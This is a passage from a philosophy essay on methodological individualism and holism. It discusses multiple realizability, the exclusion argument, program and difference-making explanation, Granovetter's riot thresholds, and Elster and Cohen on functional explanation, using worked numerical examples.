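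Sober later thought that multiple realizability proves less than this. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) begins with particular events, using an example from Putnam. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the sizes and shapes explain this and that the peg's molecules do not, because a peg of the same shape made of other molecules would have behaved the same way.

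Sober replies that an explanation with more detail than someone wants is still an explanation. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green, since its colour does not affect where it goes, but the arrangement of its molecules does. He concludes that choosing between a general explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste. He seems right about the molecules, but the choice is not only a matter of taste. Someone who wants to know whether a steel peg would also fit has a good reason to prefer the explanation in terms of shape.

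Sober offers a way to derive laws about multiply realizable kinds from laws about their realizers. Suppose that R1 brings about Q1, R2 brings about Q2, and so on. If S consists in having one of the Rs, and T in having one of the Qs, then S brings about T. Sober doesn't see why the word "or" should stop this derivation from explaining the law. After all, the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C covers water at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. A defender of Fodor can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the realizers of a mental or social kind work in different ways. Sober grants the difference but doesn't see why it should prevent a disjunction from being a law.

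He also argues that the dots at the end of the list are no objection to reduction in principle if they mean only that nobody yet knows the remaining realizers. This is a good reply to Fodor, but it doesn't help a working sociologist much, because nobody has the full list for churches or is likely to compile one. Ylikoski similarly complains that the whole debate is about how an imaginary finished theory of society would relate to an imaginary finished theory of individuals.

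The argument also depends on Nagel's model, or on a strict reading of it. Fodor assumed that a bridge law must match a kind in one science with a kind in the other, but Kim doubts that this was ever part of the classic conception. Nagel noted that a link may run in only one direction (if R, then S). Such a link is enough to show that a particular group of people makes up a church, but Nagel added that one-way links are not generally enough to deduce the laws. A law about what churches cause applies to every church, so deducing it also requires the premise that every church has one of the listed arrangements.

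Philosophers of science have since criticized Nagel's model on several other grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the model is inadequate, arguments built on it lose their significance. This matters less to individualists who only want microfoundations. Someone who asks how a depression led people to support a war does not need a bridge law for "depression". Multiple realizability is therefore a serious problem for Watkins's ideal of deduction, but it barely affects the weaker demand for microfoundations that Little and others made later.

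### Can a varied kind support laws?

Kim accepts that things of the same higher-level kind differ at lower levels, but he uses this to argue against the people who first pointed it out. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that millions of samples support the generalization that jade is green, but that every sample was in fact jadeite. We would still have good evidence that jadeite is green, but no reason to expect nephrite to be green. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is two laws joined together, and that jade is not a scientific kind.

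He thinks pain may be in the same position. Suppose studies of humans show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this happens because of how human brains are wired, the studies give us no reason to expect the same in Martians whose brains work differently.

The examples reflect a dilemma for opponents of reduction. Kim holds that sciences group things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If the realizers have different causal powers, then pain is not a single kind of cause and cannot support laws. If they have the same causal powers, then they are not so varied after all, and it is no longer clear why a list of them cannot appear in a bridge law. Opponents of reduction want pain to be uniform enough to support laws and the list of its realizers to be too mixed to appear in one, although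 pain and the list cover exactly the same cases.

Kim concludes that psychology divides into local theories, one for each type of physical structure, and that each can be reduced separately. Ruth Millikan argues similarly in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological terms name multiply realized functional properties, then the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots are necessarily different sciences. By the same reasoning, there would be no general sociology of churches, only separate studies of village parishes, national churches and so on.

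McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that multiple realizability has these consequences, and Fodor's original paper provides the basis for a reply. Even very different things have indefinitely many properties in common, and a law may depend on only a few of them. Wampum and cheques both serve as payment, and for many purposes in economics their other properties do not matter. Kim accepts a similar point. "African emerald or non-African emerald" is a disjunction, but it picks out a good kind because emeralds from different places are alike in the ways that matter.

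This reply saves laws about money, but it defends holism less successfully. If Gresham's law holds because people treat all these objects the same way, an individualist can say that the shared feature is a fact about individuals. The reply also doesn't refute Kim's point that finding an effect in one realizer of a kind is a reason to expect it in another only if the two are alike in whatever produces the effect.

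### Same kind, different effects

It is easy to slide from the claim that many arrangements of people can make up a church to the claim that it makes no difference which of them does. The second claim does not follow. Sober shows why with an example about smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A1 or A2. The probability that a smoker develops lung cancer is then a weighted average:

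p = p1w1 + p2w2

Here p1 and p2 are the probabilities of cancer for people who inhale A1 and A2, and w1 and w2 are the shares of smokers who inhale each. As an invented example, suppose p1 is 30% and p2 is 10%. If half of smokers inhale A1 and half inhale A2, 20% of smokers get cancer. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that nine in ten smokers inhale A1, the figure rises to 28%, although everyone is still smoking. Sober doubts that such an average expresses a law, if laws must hold at all times.

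Social kinds can vary in the same way. Economists usually call a market competitive if many sellers offer the same good and none is large enough to set the price. Suppose several grain markets fit this description. In each, the price of a sack in pounds is 20 minus the year's harvest in thousands of sacks. Growers together plant enough to harvest a thousand sacks for every pound they expect a sack to fetch. If they expect £10, they plant enough for 10,000 sacks, and the price is £10. Then a hailstorm cuts one year's harvest to 7,000 sacks, and the price rises to £13.

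What happens next depends on how the growers form their expectations. If they all assume that this year's price will continue, they plant 13,000 sacks and the price falls to £7. They then plant 7,000 sacks and it goes back up to £13. If they all realize that the hailstorm affected only one harvest, they plant 10,000 sacks and the price returns to £10 at once. If each sort of grower does half the planting, the price swings less and less.

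| Year | All expect last year's price | Half and half | All expect £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailstorm | £13.00 | £13.00 | £13.00 |
| 1 year later | £7.00 | £8.50 | £10.00 |
| 2 years later | £13.00 | £10.75 | £10.00 |
| 3 years later | £7.00 | £9.63 | £10.00 |

All three markets are competitive, so "competitive market" is a multiply realizable kind. In each, a grower who asks for a pound more than the going price will sell nothing, because buyers can go to a neighbour. But not all of them return to a steady price after a bad harvest. A cause is realization-robust if it would have had the same effect even if other agents or motives had realized it. Across these markets, competition is a realization-robust cause of uniform prices but not of stable ones. An economist who had studied only growers who expect £10 might easily have concluded that it was a realization-robust cause of both.

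The example also shows why an agent-agnostic claim needs to state which replacements it covers. In the market that swings between £7 and £13, any grower could sell the farm to someone else who goes by last year's price, and the swings would continue exactly as before. But the swings depend heavily on how the growers think, so the claim is false if it also covers replacing them all with people who think differently.

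An agent-agnostic claim is therefore a claim that an effect stays the same, or nearly the same, over a stated range of realizers. Whether it does is an empirical matter. Neither supervenience nor multiple realizability can establish it, because supervenience concerns only what social facts depend on, and multiple realizability only what can make up a kind. According to Bradie, in *Individualism and Holism in the Social Sciences*, Kincaid came to regard the whole dispute between individualists and holists as empirical rather than conceptual. That may go too far for questions about what counts as an explanation, but it is right about whether an effect stays the same across realizers. Retelling a story with different agents in the roles, as Critch does with his story about AI companies, can clarify the intended range, but it is not evidence that the outcome would be the same.

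Jackson and Pettit claim that if the actual thieves had kept their jobs, other people would have turned to theft. This claim also holds only within a limited range of cases, which they leave mostly implicit. It is plausible if those others would also have been short of money and prospects. But in another city with the same unemployment rate, most of the unemployed could have generous benefits or expect to be back at work within a month, and the claim gives no reason to think that crime would rise as much there.

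## When a structure explains an outcome whoever fills it

Suppose Jackson and Pettit are right that, in a particular city, other people would have turned to theft if the actual thieves had kept their jobs. An individualist can still object that particular people committed all the extra crimes, and that once we have listed those people and their motives, the unemployment rate seems to explain nothing more.

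### The exclusion argument

Philosophers know this objection as the exclusion argument. Kim developed it as a problem about minds and brains, but it applies equally to a social fact S, the arrangement of people R that realizes it, and an effect E. In the crime case, S is the rise in unemployment, R is the particular people who lost their jobs, with their debts and grievances, and E is the rise in crime. The argument has four premises:

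1. R was enough to bring about E.
2. R realizes S, but S is not the same thing as R, since other layoffs could have produced the same rate.
3. If one thing was enough to bring about an event, nothing else at that moment also caused it, unless the event had two independent causes, as when two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same time.
4. S and R are not independent like the two shots, because the unemployment rate depends on who is out of work.

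So S did not cause E. Philosophers would call S epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the real cause but has no effects of its own, just as a steam engine's whistle does nothing to move the train.

Individualists should be wary of this argument, because a thief's decision to steal is related to events in the thief's brain much as unemployment is related to facts about individuals. If those brain events were enough to move the thief's hands, the same premises imply that the decision caused nothing. Individualists want explanations to end in beliefs and desires, so they need a reason why the argument rules out unemployment as a cause but not decisions.

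Kim's own solution for minds was reduction, on which a belief can be a cause if it is nothing more than the brain state that realizes it. An individualist could likewise say that the rise in unemployment caused the crimes because the rise was nothing more than those particular layoffs. Holists who rely on multiple realizability can't accept this reduction, so they have to reject one of the premises or show that S can explain E without causing it.

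### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit accept that individuals do all the causing, but deny that this makes the unemployment rate irrelevant. One of their examples is a sealed glass container that cracks when the water inside it boils. A few fast-moving molecules hit a weak spot and break the first bonds in the glass. The boiling adds no force to that of the molecules. But so many molecules in boiling water hit the glass hard that if these few had missed, others would soon have cracked it.

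In their terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack, by analogy with computer software. A printing program ensures that suitable currents will flow through the printer, although only the currents move its parts. A program explanation cites a higher-level property that ensures that some lower-level cause or other will produce the outcome. On this view, high unemployment ensures that enough people will have a motive and an opportunity to steal.

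*Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023), a sympathetic account of the model, credits Jackson and Pettit with giving some legitimacy to the idea that social structures have real causal efficacy. This slightly overstates the role they give structures. Jackson and Pettit call only the lower-level causes "efficacious" and describe the programming property as causally relevant. They can therefore accept the conclusion of the exclusion argument, if "cause" means whatever directly produces the effect, and still hold that the unemployment rate explains the crimes.

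Their reason is that the two explanations of the crime rate contain different information. The unemployment explanation contains what they call modally comparative information, which is about what the actual course of events shares with other ways things could have gone. Crime would have risen in those cases too, with different thieves. The list of thieves contains modally contrastive information, which distinguishes the actual course of events from the alternatives by specifying who stole and why.

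The difference matters in practice. A police chief who plans to arrest the forty most active thieves needs to know whether forty others would replace them, which even a full account of those forty would not show. The unemployment rate, by contrast, would not help a detective find out who broke into a particular shop.

Jackson and Pettit used this difference to argue against a common preference for detailed explanations. Elster had written that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself", and the political theorist Michael Taylor thought a good explanation should be as detailed as possible. If Jackson and Pettit are right, a more detailed explanation can be worse for some purposes, because someone who learns every detail of what happened may still not know what would have happened if those details had been different.

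The weak point is the word "ensures". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes their claim to be that, given the rise in unemployment, a rise in crime was "almost bound to occur". Physics gives us excellent reasons to believe something similar about the boiling water, but the evidence about crime is much less favourable. The American unemployment rate doubled from 5% to 10% between January 2008 and October 2009, yet the FBI recorded fewer violent crimes and fewer property crimes in 2008 than in 2007, and fewer again in 2009. A rise in unemployment therefore does not by itself ensure a rise in crime, though it may have had an effect that other changes offset. A program explanation of crime would have to mention whatever else was needed.

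### The structure as the difference-maker

A bolder answer is that the structure is sometimes the cause and the actual arrangement of people is not. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science*, defend it with an account of causation on which a cause is whatever systematically makes a difference to the effect. S causes E if both of these conditionals are true:

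- If S occurs, E occurs.
- If S does not occur, E does not occur.

Both conditionals cover only the cases most like the actual one, including those in which S occurs in a slightly different way. If those variations were excluded, "if S occurs, E occurs" would be trivially true whenever S and E had both in fact occurred.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave an example of how such a test can favour the more general cause. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck. But if the card had not been scarlet, it would most likely have been another shade of red and the pigeon would still have pecked, so the card's being red made the difference.

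The same reasoning applies to social facts. Let R1 be the arrangement of people that actually realizes S, and R2 a slightly different arrangement that would also have realized it. If S is a realization-robust cause of E, then R2 would have led to E as well. If R1 occurs, E occurs. But the smallest change that removes R1 replaces it with R2, and E still occurs. The conditional "if R1 does not occur, E does not occur" is therefore false, so by this test R1 is not the cause of E.

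S passes the difference-making test if E would not have happened without S. The exclusion argument relied on the assumption that anything sufficient for an effect rules out other causes. On the difference-making account, R1 was sufficient for E but did not cause it, so R1 cannot rule out S as a cause.

List and Spiekermann illustrate this with the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, which ended without a binding treaty. They suggest that it failed at least partly because there were many parties without a common interest. Here S is that condition, R1 is the actual delegates with their beliefs and temperaments, and E is the failure. If some governments had sent other negotiators, S would still have held and the summit would probably still have failed. So it is false that the summit would have succeeded without those particular delegates. If it would have succeeded with few parties or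 a common interest, then S was the cause.

The argument is persuasive about the delegates, but less so about S. In Paris in 2015, nearly two hundred parties, still with conflicting interests, adopted an agreement. One could reply that they succeeded only because they let each country choose its own target, and that they would have failed to agree on binding cuts, which is harder. That may well be right, but then the cause of the failure in Copenhagen includes what the parties were trying to agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the summit an anecdotal illustration, and establishing either conditional would take much more evidence.

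The test can also favour the individual level. Suppose a court requires unanimity, and a jury cannot reach a verdict because one juror refuses to convict. Almost any other twelve people from the same town would have convicted on the same evidence. The unanimity rule was necessary for the deadlock, but not every jury hearing this case under the rule would deadlock. The presence of this juror satisfies both conditionals, so an explanation that mentions only the rule leaves out what made the difference.

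Sometimes an individual-level fact and a group-level fact both make a difference to an outcome. Suppose a club needs ten members to keep its hall and has exactly ten, with nobody waiting to join. If any of them had left, the club would have had nine members and lost the hall. The fact that these ten people belong and the fact that the club has ten members therefore both make a difference to whether it keeps the hall.

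| Case | If slightly different people had been there | Does the structure pass? | Do the actual people pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, as List and Spiekermann describe it | Same structure, same outcome | Yes | No |
| Deadlocked jury | Same structure, different outcome | No | Yes |
| Club with exactly ten members | No club of ten | Yes | Yes |

The results depend on the difference-making account of causation. Someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect through some physical process can still say that the delegates caused the failure, since they did all the talking and refusing. The test is useful whichever account is right, because anyone deciding whether to replace the delegates wants to know whether replacing them would make a difference.

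A more serious problem for holists is that R1 fails the test because it is so specific, and an individualist can describe the same people more vaguely. "Many delegates wanted incompatible things, and each could block an agreement" is a statement about individuals, at least by the generous standards most individualists use. It would have remained true with other delegates, so it passes the test about as well as S does. Watkins could have accepted it, since he let the individuals in his explanations remain anonymous. List and Spiekermann can answer that for some social facts, the only accurate description in terms of individuals would be an endless list of arrangements joined by "or". But they would have to show this for each case, and it does not seem to be true of Copenhagen. Their test gives a good reason to leave out irrelevant detail, but that detail does not always include the individuals.

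### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) by looking at the questions people ask. He argued that anyone who asks for an explanation has a contrast in mind, even if they don't state it. In his opening example, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly answered that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

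Garfinkel's contrasts are between possible answers to a question. They have little to do with Jackson and Pettit's "contrastive information", and a structure can explain a contrast in Garfinkel's sense.

Garfinkel's best example for social science is a class of fifty students whose teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because she wrote an original and thoughtful final paper. That explains why Mary got the A rather than Bob, but not why only one student got an A, because the teacher would still have given one A if everybody had written papers as good as Mary's. Even fifty true explanations of this sort, one for each student, would not explain why the grades were distributed as they were. The teacher's rule explains the distribution, whoever the students are. Garfinkel thought people often make the same mistake about unemployment when they cite differences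 between workers to explain why there are too few jobs.

The example only partly supports holism, since one teacher chose the grading rule. But it does show that facts about the people who fill the positions may not explain how many positions there are.

Van Bouwel's explanation of why the French Revolution came in 1789 and not in 1750 works this way, because the French state was financially weak only in 1789. That weakness does not explain why Parisians stormed the Bastille on 14 July and not a month earlier, since the state was weak on both dates. A better explanation is that Louis XVI dismissed Jacques Necker, a popular minister, on 11 July, and the news alarmed Paris. The king's decision matters a good deal to the timing of the storming, but hardly at all to why the Revolution came in 1789 and not in 1750.

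Van Bouwel also thinks that explanations in terms of individuals can mislead people who ask why one thing happened rather than another. Such an explanation typically identifies one set of changes that would have altered the outcome, but it may not show which other changes would also have altered it or which would have made no difference. A historian could trace the attack on the Bastille to Necker's dismissal without showing that Paris would have stayed calm if the king had kept him.

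If the best explanation depends on the question, it also depends on what the questioner wants to know. In 2002, the philosopher Erik Weber and Van Bouwel used this point to object to Jackson and Pettit's argument that social science needs structural explanations because they contain comparative information. Weber and Van Bouwel replied that practical considerations may decide whether anyone finds that information more interesting than the details about individuals. For example, neither the police chief nor the detective has the better explanation of crime in general.

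An explanation in social terms may also be easier to establish and to teach, as Todd Jones pointed out. The philosopher of economics Julian Reiss observed that an increase in the money supply tends to raise prices through many different kinds of individual behaviour. An economist who wants one explanation for many episodes of inflation may therefore prefer to leave individuals out, although someone studying a single episode may want to include them.

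Van Bouwel concludes that social science needs both kinds of explanation, which he calls explanatory pluralism. This seems right, though a person's interests determine only whether they ask what would have happened with other people in place, not what the answer is. If forty others are ready to take over, forty arrests will not reduce crime, even if the police chief badly wants them to.

### Granovetter's riot

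The peculiarities of individuals do not always cancel out in a large group, so a large social outcome may not be realization-robust. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) contains a well-known example. The models cover situations in which people choose between two options, and the benefits and drawbacks of each depend on how many others choose it. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks.

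Suppose a hundred people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

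If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the riot ends with one rioter. The first person still breaks a window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. As Granovetter remarked, newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

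Let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or less. When k people are rioting, N(k) people are willing to riot. In general, the riot grows as long as N(k) is larger than k and stops at the first k for which they are equal. In the original crowd, N(k) = k + 1 at every step, so one more person is always ready to join. In the changed crowd, N(1) = 1, so the riot stops with one rioter.

The first riot depended on how the thresholds were distributed, down to the single person with a threshold of 1. Explaining it only by the gathering of a hundred people with an average threshold of about 50 fails List and Spiekermann's test, because it is false that everyone riots whenever such a crowd gathers. A slightly different crowd would have fitted the same description without rioting.

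The result does not depend on who that person was. If two people in the original crowd exchanged thresholds, all hundred would still riot. They would also all riot if the person with threshold 1 acted without waiting for anyone else. The riot is therefore agent-agnostic over some replacements and extremely sensitive to others. But exchanging thresholds might change the outcome if people paid more attention to their friends than to strangers, because then it would matter where in the crowd each threshold was.

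A change in the crowd as a whole can have an equally abrupt effect. Suppose that thresholds in a crowd of a hundred follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12, the model predicts about four rioters, but with 13 it predicts that almost everyone will riot. Someone who surveyed both crowds might easily treat such a small difference as sampling error.

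The counterexample is itself rather fragile. Suppose one bystander in the crowd where the riot stopped throws a stone on impulse, regardless of their threshold. There are now two rioters, so the two people with a threshold of 2 join them, and soon all hundred are rioting. If impulsive acts are common, both crowds are likely to riot sooner or later. Real crowds may therefore be more predictable than the original example suggests.

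Some crowds are much more robust. Suppose the thresholds run only from 0 to 49, with two people at each. The number of rioters goes from 0 to 2, then 6, 14, 30, 62 and 100. Replacing any one person with someone who would never riot still leaves the other 99 rioting, because at each step more people join than are needed to keep the riot growing. But if both people with a threshold of 0 had stayed at home, nobody would have started the riot.

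In this crowd, robustness comes from having more willing people than the riot needs. Elsewhere it may come from competition or other pressures that remove people who act differently. Anyone who claims that an outcome is realization-robust has to show that some such source of robustness was present. Jackson and Pettit's claim about replacement thieves is more plausible for burglary, where most people decide without considering how many others are doing it, than for looting, where a few early looters may determine whether hundreds join in.

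## Functional explanation and the missing feedback loop

Some social scientists use functional explanations, which explain why a practice or institution persists by its effects, usually its benefits to some group. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the claim that the state persists because it serves the ruling class. On this view, the state will last as long as it serves whoever owns the factories, even as ministers, police officers and factory owners retire or die and others replace them.

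Non-Marxists also reason this way. *Functional Explanation in Economics* finds similar logic among economists who explain economic arrangements by their efficiency. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, find it in recent sociology. Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, for instance, has argued that racial structures exist because they benefit members of the dominant race.

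In the 1980s Elster objected that Marxist explanations of this kind "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Even if the state benefits the ruling class, the benefit won't keep the state going unless somebody responds to it in a way that does. In an essay in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer 1986), Elster complained that Marxists often skip this step by treating capital as if it were a single person who looks after its own needs.

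Functional explanations are about practices that continue or recur, so Elster did not rely on the older objection that effects come after their causes and therefore cannot explain them. The thefts a police force prevented last year might explain why shopkeepers still pay for it, even though the thefts it will prevent next year can't explain why it exists now.

### Elster's five conditions

In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster set out what a valid functional explanation requires. A practice X has an effect F on a group Z, and F explains X only if:

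1. F is an effect of X.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The members of Z do not recognize F, or do not recognize that X causes it.
5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Let X be the state, Z the owners of large businesses, and F the protection of their profits. Marxist explanations usually do best on conditions 1 and 2. Courts enforce contracts and police guard warehouses, so owners plausibly do better with a state than without one.

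Conditions 3 and 4 are harder to meet, because owners know that courts enforce contracts, and many legislators intend them to. Elster wanted to distinguish functional explanations from intentional ones. If legislators pass a law because they expect it to raise profits, their expectation explains the law, even if profits then fall. Erik Olin Wright, replying to seminar comments in Williams (2004), *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, describes this as the difference between explaining something by its anticipated effects and explaining it by its actual effects.

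The sociologist Robert Merton discussed a case in which the expected and actual effects of a practice differ. The Hopi of Arizona held ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies cannot affect the weather, so rain could explain them only as an expected effect. Merton thought that they also reinforced kinship ties and so helped the group to survive, which is an actual effect that the participants may not have noticed.

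Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call conditions 3 and 4 an "enormous mistake". They argue that few recurring practices have effects that nobody involved notices, and that claims about benefits nobody recognizes are hard to refute. They seem right at least about condition 4. Suppose some shopkeepers hire a watchman to please a friend, notice a year later that thefts have fallen, and therefore renew his contract. The fall in thefts maintains the practice because the shopkeepers recognize it.

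Condition 5 is the one that typical explanations fail to establish, and they often don't address it. Wright illustrates the gap with a study of breakfast. If breakfast helps children do better at school, that is an effect of breakfast. To explain breakfast functionally, we would also have to show that doing better at school leads children to keep eating it. Merton's explanation of the Hopi ceremonies similarly needs an account of how stronger kinship ties led people to hold the next ceremony.

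A loop that passes through a whole class must also give its individual members a reason to act. Some Marxists held that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed workers to hold down wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an individual capitalist has no incentive to help maintain it. In an invented example with 1,000 equal firms, each new hire pushes up wages enough to cost the firms £20,000 a year in total, or £20 each. A firm that can make £5,000 from another worker will hire one, although capitalists as a class lose £15,000. Their common interest in unemployment therefore does not explain why it exists.

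Elster also noticed that people can benefit from an event they had no part in. Employers gain when workers quarrel among themselves. Some employers have no doubt encouraged such quarrels, but others may have been lucky. The sociologist Georg Simmel called the first case *divide et impera* (divide and rule) and the second *tertius gaudens* (the third party who rejoices).

Marxists could also choose over what period to count the benefits, and to whom. They could say that a subsidy serves capitalists because it raises profits at once, and that a limit on working hours serves them in the long run because it keeps the workforce healthy, even though it lowers profits now. Elster thought that this freedom had made Marxist explanations lax. If every possible policy serves the ruling class over some period, saying that the state serves that class does not help us predict which policies it will adopt.

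### Cohen's consequence laws

The philosopher G. A. Cohen believed that Marx's theory of history makes sense only as a set of functional explanations. Marx held that technology explains the property system, but also that the property system has large effects on technology. Cohen reconciled these claims by reading Marx as saying that a property system exists because it helps technology develop.

Cohen agreed with Elster that a practice's benefits do not by themselves explain why it exists. In a chapter that Roemer reprints, he imagines ten communities that are close to collapse because they have no religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, because people there like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need is not why it adopted one. Historians can easily mistake such a need for the cause, because they arrive later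 and find only the survivor.

Unlike Elster, Cohen thought we could accept a functional explanation without knowing the feedback loop. In his main example, small workshops in some industries give way to large factories, which can produce the same goods more cheaply. Suppose we find that factories grow when growth would cut costs, and not otherwise. Cohen thought we could then reasonably conclude that they grow because growth would cut costs, even if we don't know whether managers planned the growth or competition drove out the smaller workshops.

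The savings themselves come too late to cause the growth. But even before a factory expands, it is already true that expanding would save money, and this is the fact that Cohen's explanation cites. He backs such explanations with what he calls consequence laws. If A is a practice and B its effect, Elster writes the law as:

If (if A, then B), then A.

In other words, a practice comes about whenever it would have a certain effect. The inner "if A, then B" has to mean "A would bring about B", because elementary logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the formula would then imply that A always happens. In the running example, a consequence law might be that a state persists whenever it would further the interests of the ruling class.

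Cohen compares this with biology before Darwin. Naturalists who didn't know about natural selection could see how closely animals' bodies fitted their ways of life, and could reasonably infer that animals had these features because the features were useful. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about genetics but sees insects develop resistance to one pesticide after another will conclude that they develop it because it protects them. The same is true of explanations that aren't functional, since people knew that striking a match lights it long before they knew about oxygen.

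Cohen did think that adding a mechanism makes an explanation fuller, and he called this an elaboration. In a purposive elaboration of the claim about the state, property owners would know they benefit from the state and campaign to keep it as it is. In a Darwinian one, states that neglected owners might have lost wars to states that protected them. Cohen also describes a Lamarckian kind, in which an institution adapts through use without anybody planning the change or any rival failing. For example, judges might gradually reinterpret old laws to settle merchants' disputes. Finally, owners might deceive themselves into believing that a strong state is for everyone's sake, because that belief suits them.

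This defence does not commit Cohen to functionalism, the view of anthropologists such as Bronislaw Malinowski that every custom serves some vital function for society as a whole. One can explain a particular law by its benefits to employers while believing many other laws benefit nobody.

### Correlation and preemption

Elster replied that a consequence law may be true even though the effect does not explain the practice. His example came from the historian Paul Veyne's account of why people in classical antiquity accepted their rulers. According to Veyne, where inequality was severe, people who had no hope of improving their position stopped wanting to, in order to spare themselves frustration. Severe inequality also made this resignation useful to the rulers, since under moderate inequality people would not have revolted anyway. So resignation occurred whenever it would be useful to the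 rulers, but severe inequality explains both the resignation and its usefulness.

The same could be true of the state. A productive economy generates both the taxes that keep a state running and the profits that the state protects. States might then last longest where they benefit owners most, even if no owner ever acted to preserve them.

Elster's other objection is preemption, in which one cause acts before another can. He changes Veyne's story by supposing that the rulers could have persuaded their subjects to accept them, and would have done so if the subjects had not already accepted them. The usefulness of resignation now guarantees that it will occur. But the subjects resign themselves before the rulers need to persuade them, so its usefulness does not explain why it occurred in this case.

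As Elster acknowledged, both problems also affect ordinary causal laws. Researchers usually deal with them by filling in the steps between cause and effect. Elster once thought that the only way to improve a functional explanation was to replace it with a causal one. By 1986 he had changed his mind, and he used social mobility to explain why. Suppose a regime prospers when talented workers can rise into the ruling class. Prosperity creates more openings and makes the regime seem legitimate. People then try to better themselves instead of rebelling, which leads to more mobility.

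Someone might know only that mobility occurs whenever it would make the regime prosper. They could improve this explanation by discovering that prosperity increases legitimacy and creates openings. It would still be a functional explanation, because they would not yet know how legitimacy leads back to mobility. Filling in that step would complete the causal loop. Elster therefore called functional explanation "second-best", but conceded that Cohen's position was hard to fault in principle.

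Elster's remaining objections were practical. The rise of capitalism, for example, seems to be the only instance of the law that would explain it. It is also hard to know when a property system has become the best one for developing technology. He thought researchers would do better to look for a mechanism than for more instances. He was also unwilling to assume that something like natural selection must be at work, except in competition between firms. He argued that most social environments change too quickly for institutions to adapt to them.

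Cohen seems to be right about what could count as evidence, and Elster seems to be right that Marxists had little of it. Biologists can observe many species of insect, test many pesticides and compare treated fields with untreated ones. But there are only about two hundred states, many of which copied their institutions from others or had them imposed by an empire, and there are hardly any modern societies without a state to compare them with. To support a consequence law about the state, one would need cases in which a state stopped serving its ruling class and fell for that reason.

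Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's mechanism-based view of explanation supports functional explanation better than Cohen's law-based view. This is plausible because tracing a working feedback loop answers both of Elster's objections, while only confirming a consequence law may answer neither.

### Stinchcombe's loop

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had described a suitable kind of loop in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968). As Williams quotes him, he held that functional explanations are "merely a special case of causal theory". Their distinctive feature is a homeostatic variable, which is something that tends to stay near a certain level, as body temperature does. The loop works as follows:

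1. Some outside pressure pushes the variable away from its usual level.
2. The change leads people to do more of some activity.
3. The activity pushes the variable back.
4. As the variable recovers, people have less reason to increase the activity further, but they must continue it for as long as the pressure lasts.

Malinowski's account of magic in the Trobriand Islands fits this pattern. Fishing on the open sea was dangerous and uncertain, which made the islanders anxious. Anxiety led them to perform magic, which calmed them. If this is right, people should use more magic where fishing is more dangerous. Malinowski reported that they used it on the open sea but not in the calm lagoon.

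The sociologist Fred Block proposed a loop like this for the state in 1977 in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. In his account, when a government adopts a policy that reduces profits, owners invest less, so people lose their jobs and tax revenue falls. Ministers need both revenue and votes, so they soften the policy, and investment recovers. Elster likewise discusses models of bargaining over wages and profits, in which capitalists invest only if they expect to keep some of the return.

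Block's loop avoids the weakness of the reserve army story, because an owner who holds back investment does so to avoid a loss and need not care about other capitalists. The loop would also work with different owners and ministers, provided that owners want a return and can put their money elsewhere, and that ministers depend on investment. A government that lived on oil revenue might not respond the same way. Even where the loop works, it explains why policies favourable to business persist, but does not show that the state itself persists because it serves business.

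Such a loop also does not guarantee a steady outcome. Suppose a country gets the £100 billion of investment it needs each year when its tax on profits is 20%, and each additional point of tax reduces investment by £2 billion. A new government raises the tax to 30%, and investment falls to £80 billion. If ministers then cut the tax by a quarter of a point for each £1 billion of shortfall, it falls to 25% the next year, then to 22.5%, and gradually returns to 20%. In general, if g is the gap between the actual tax and 20%, then:

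next year's g = (1 − ab) × this year's g

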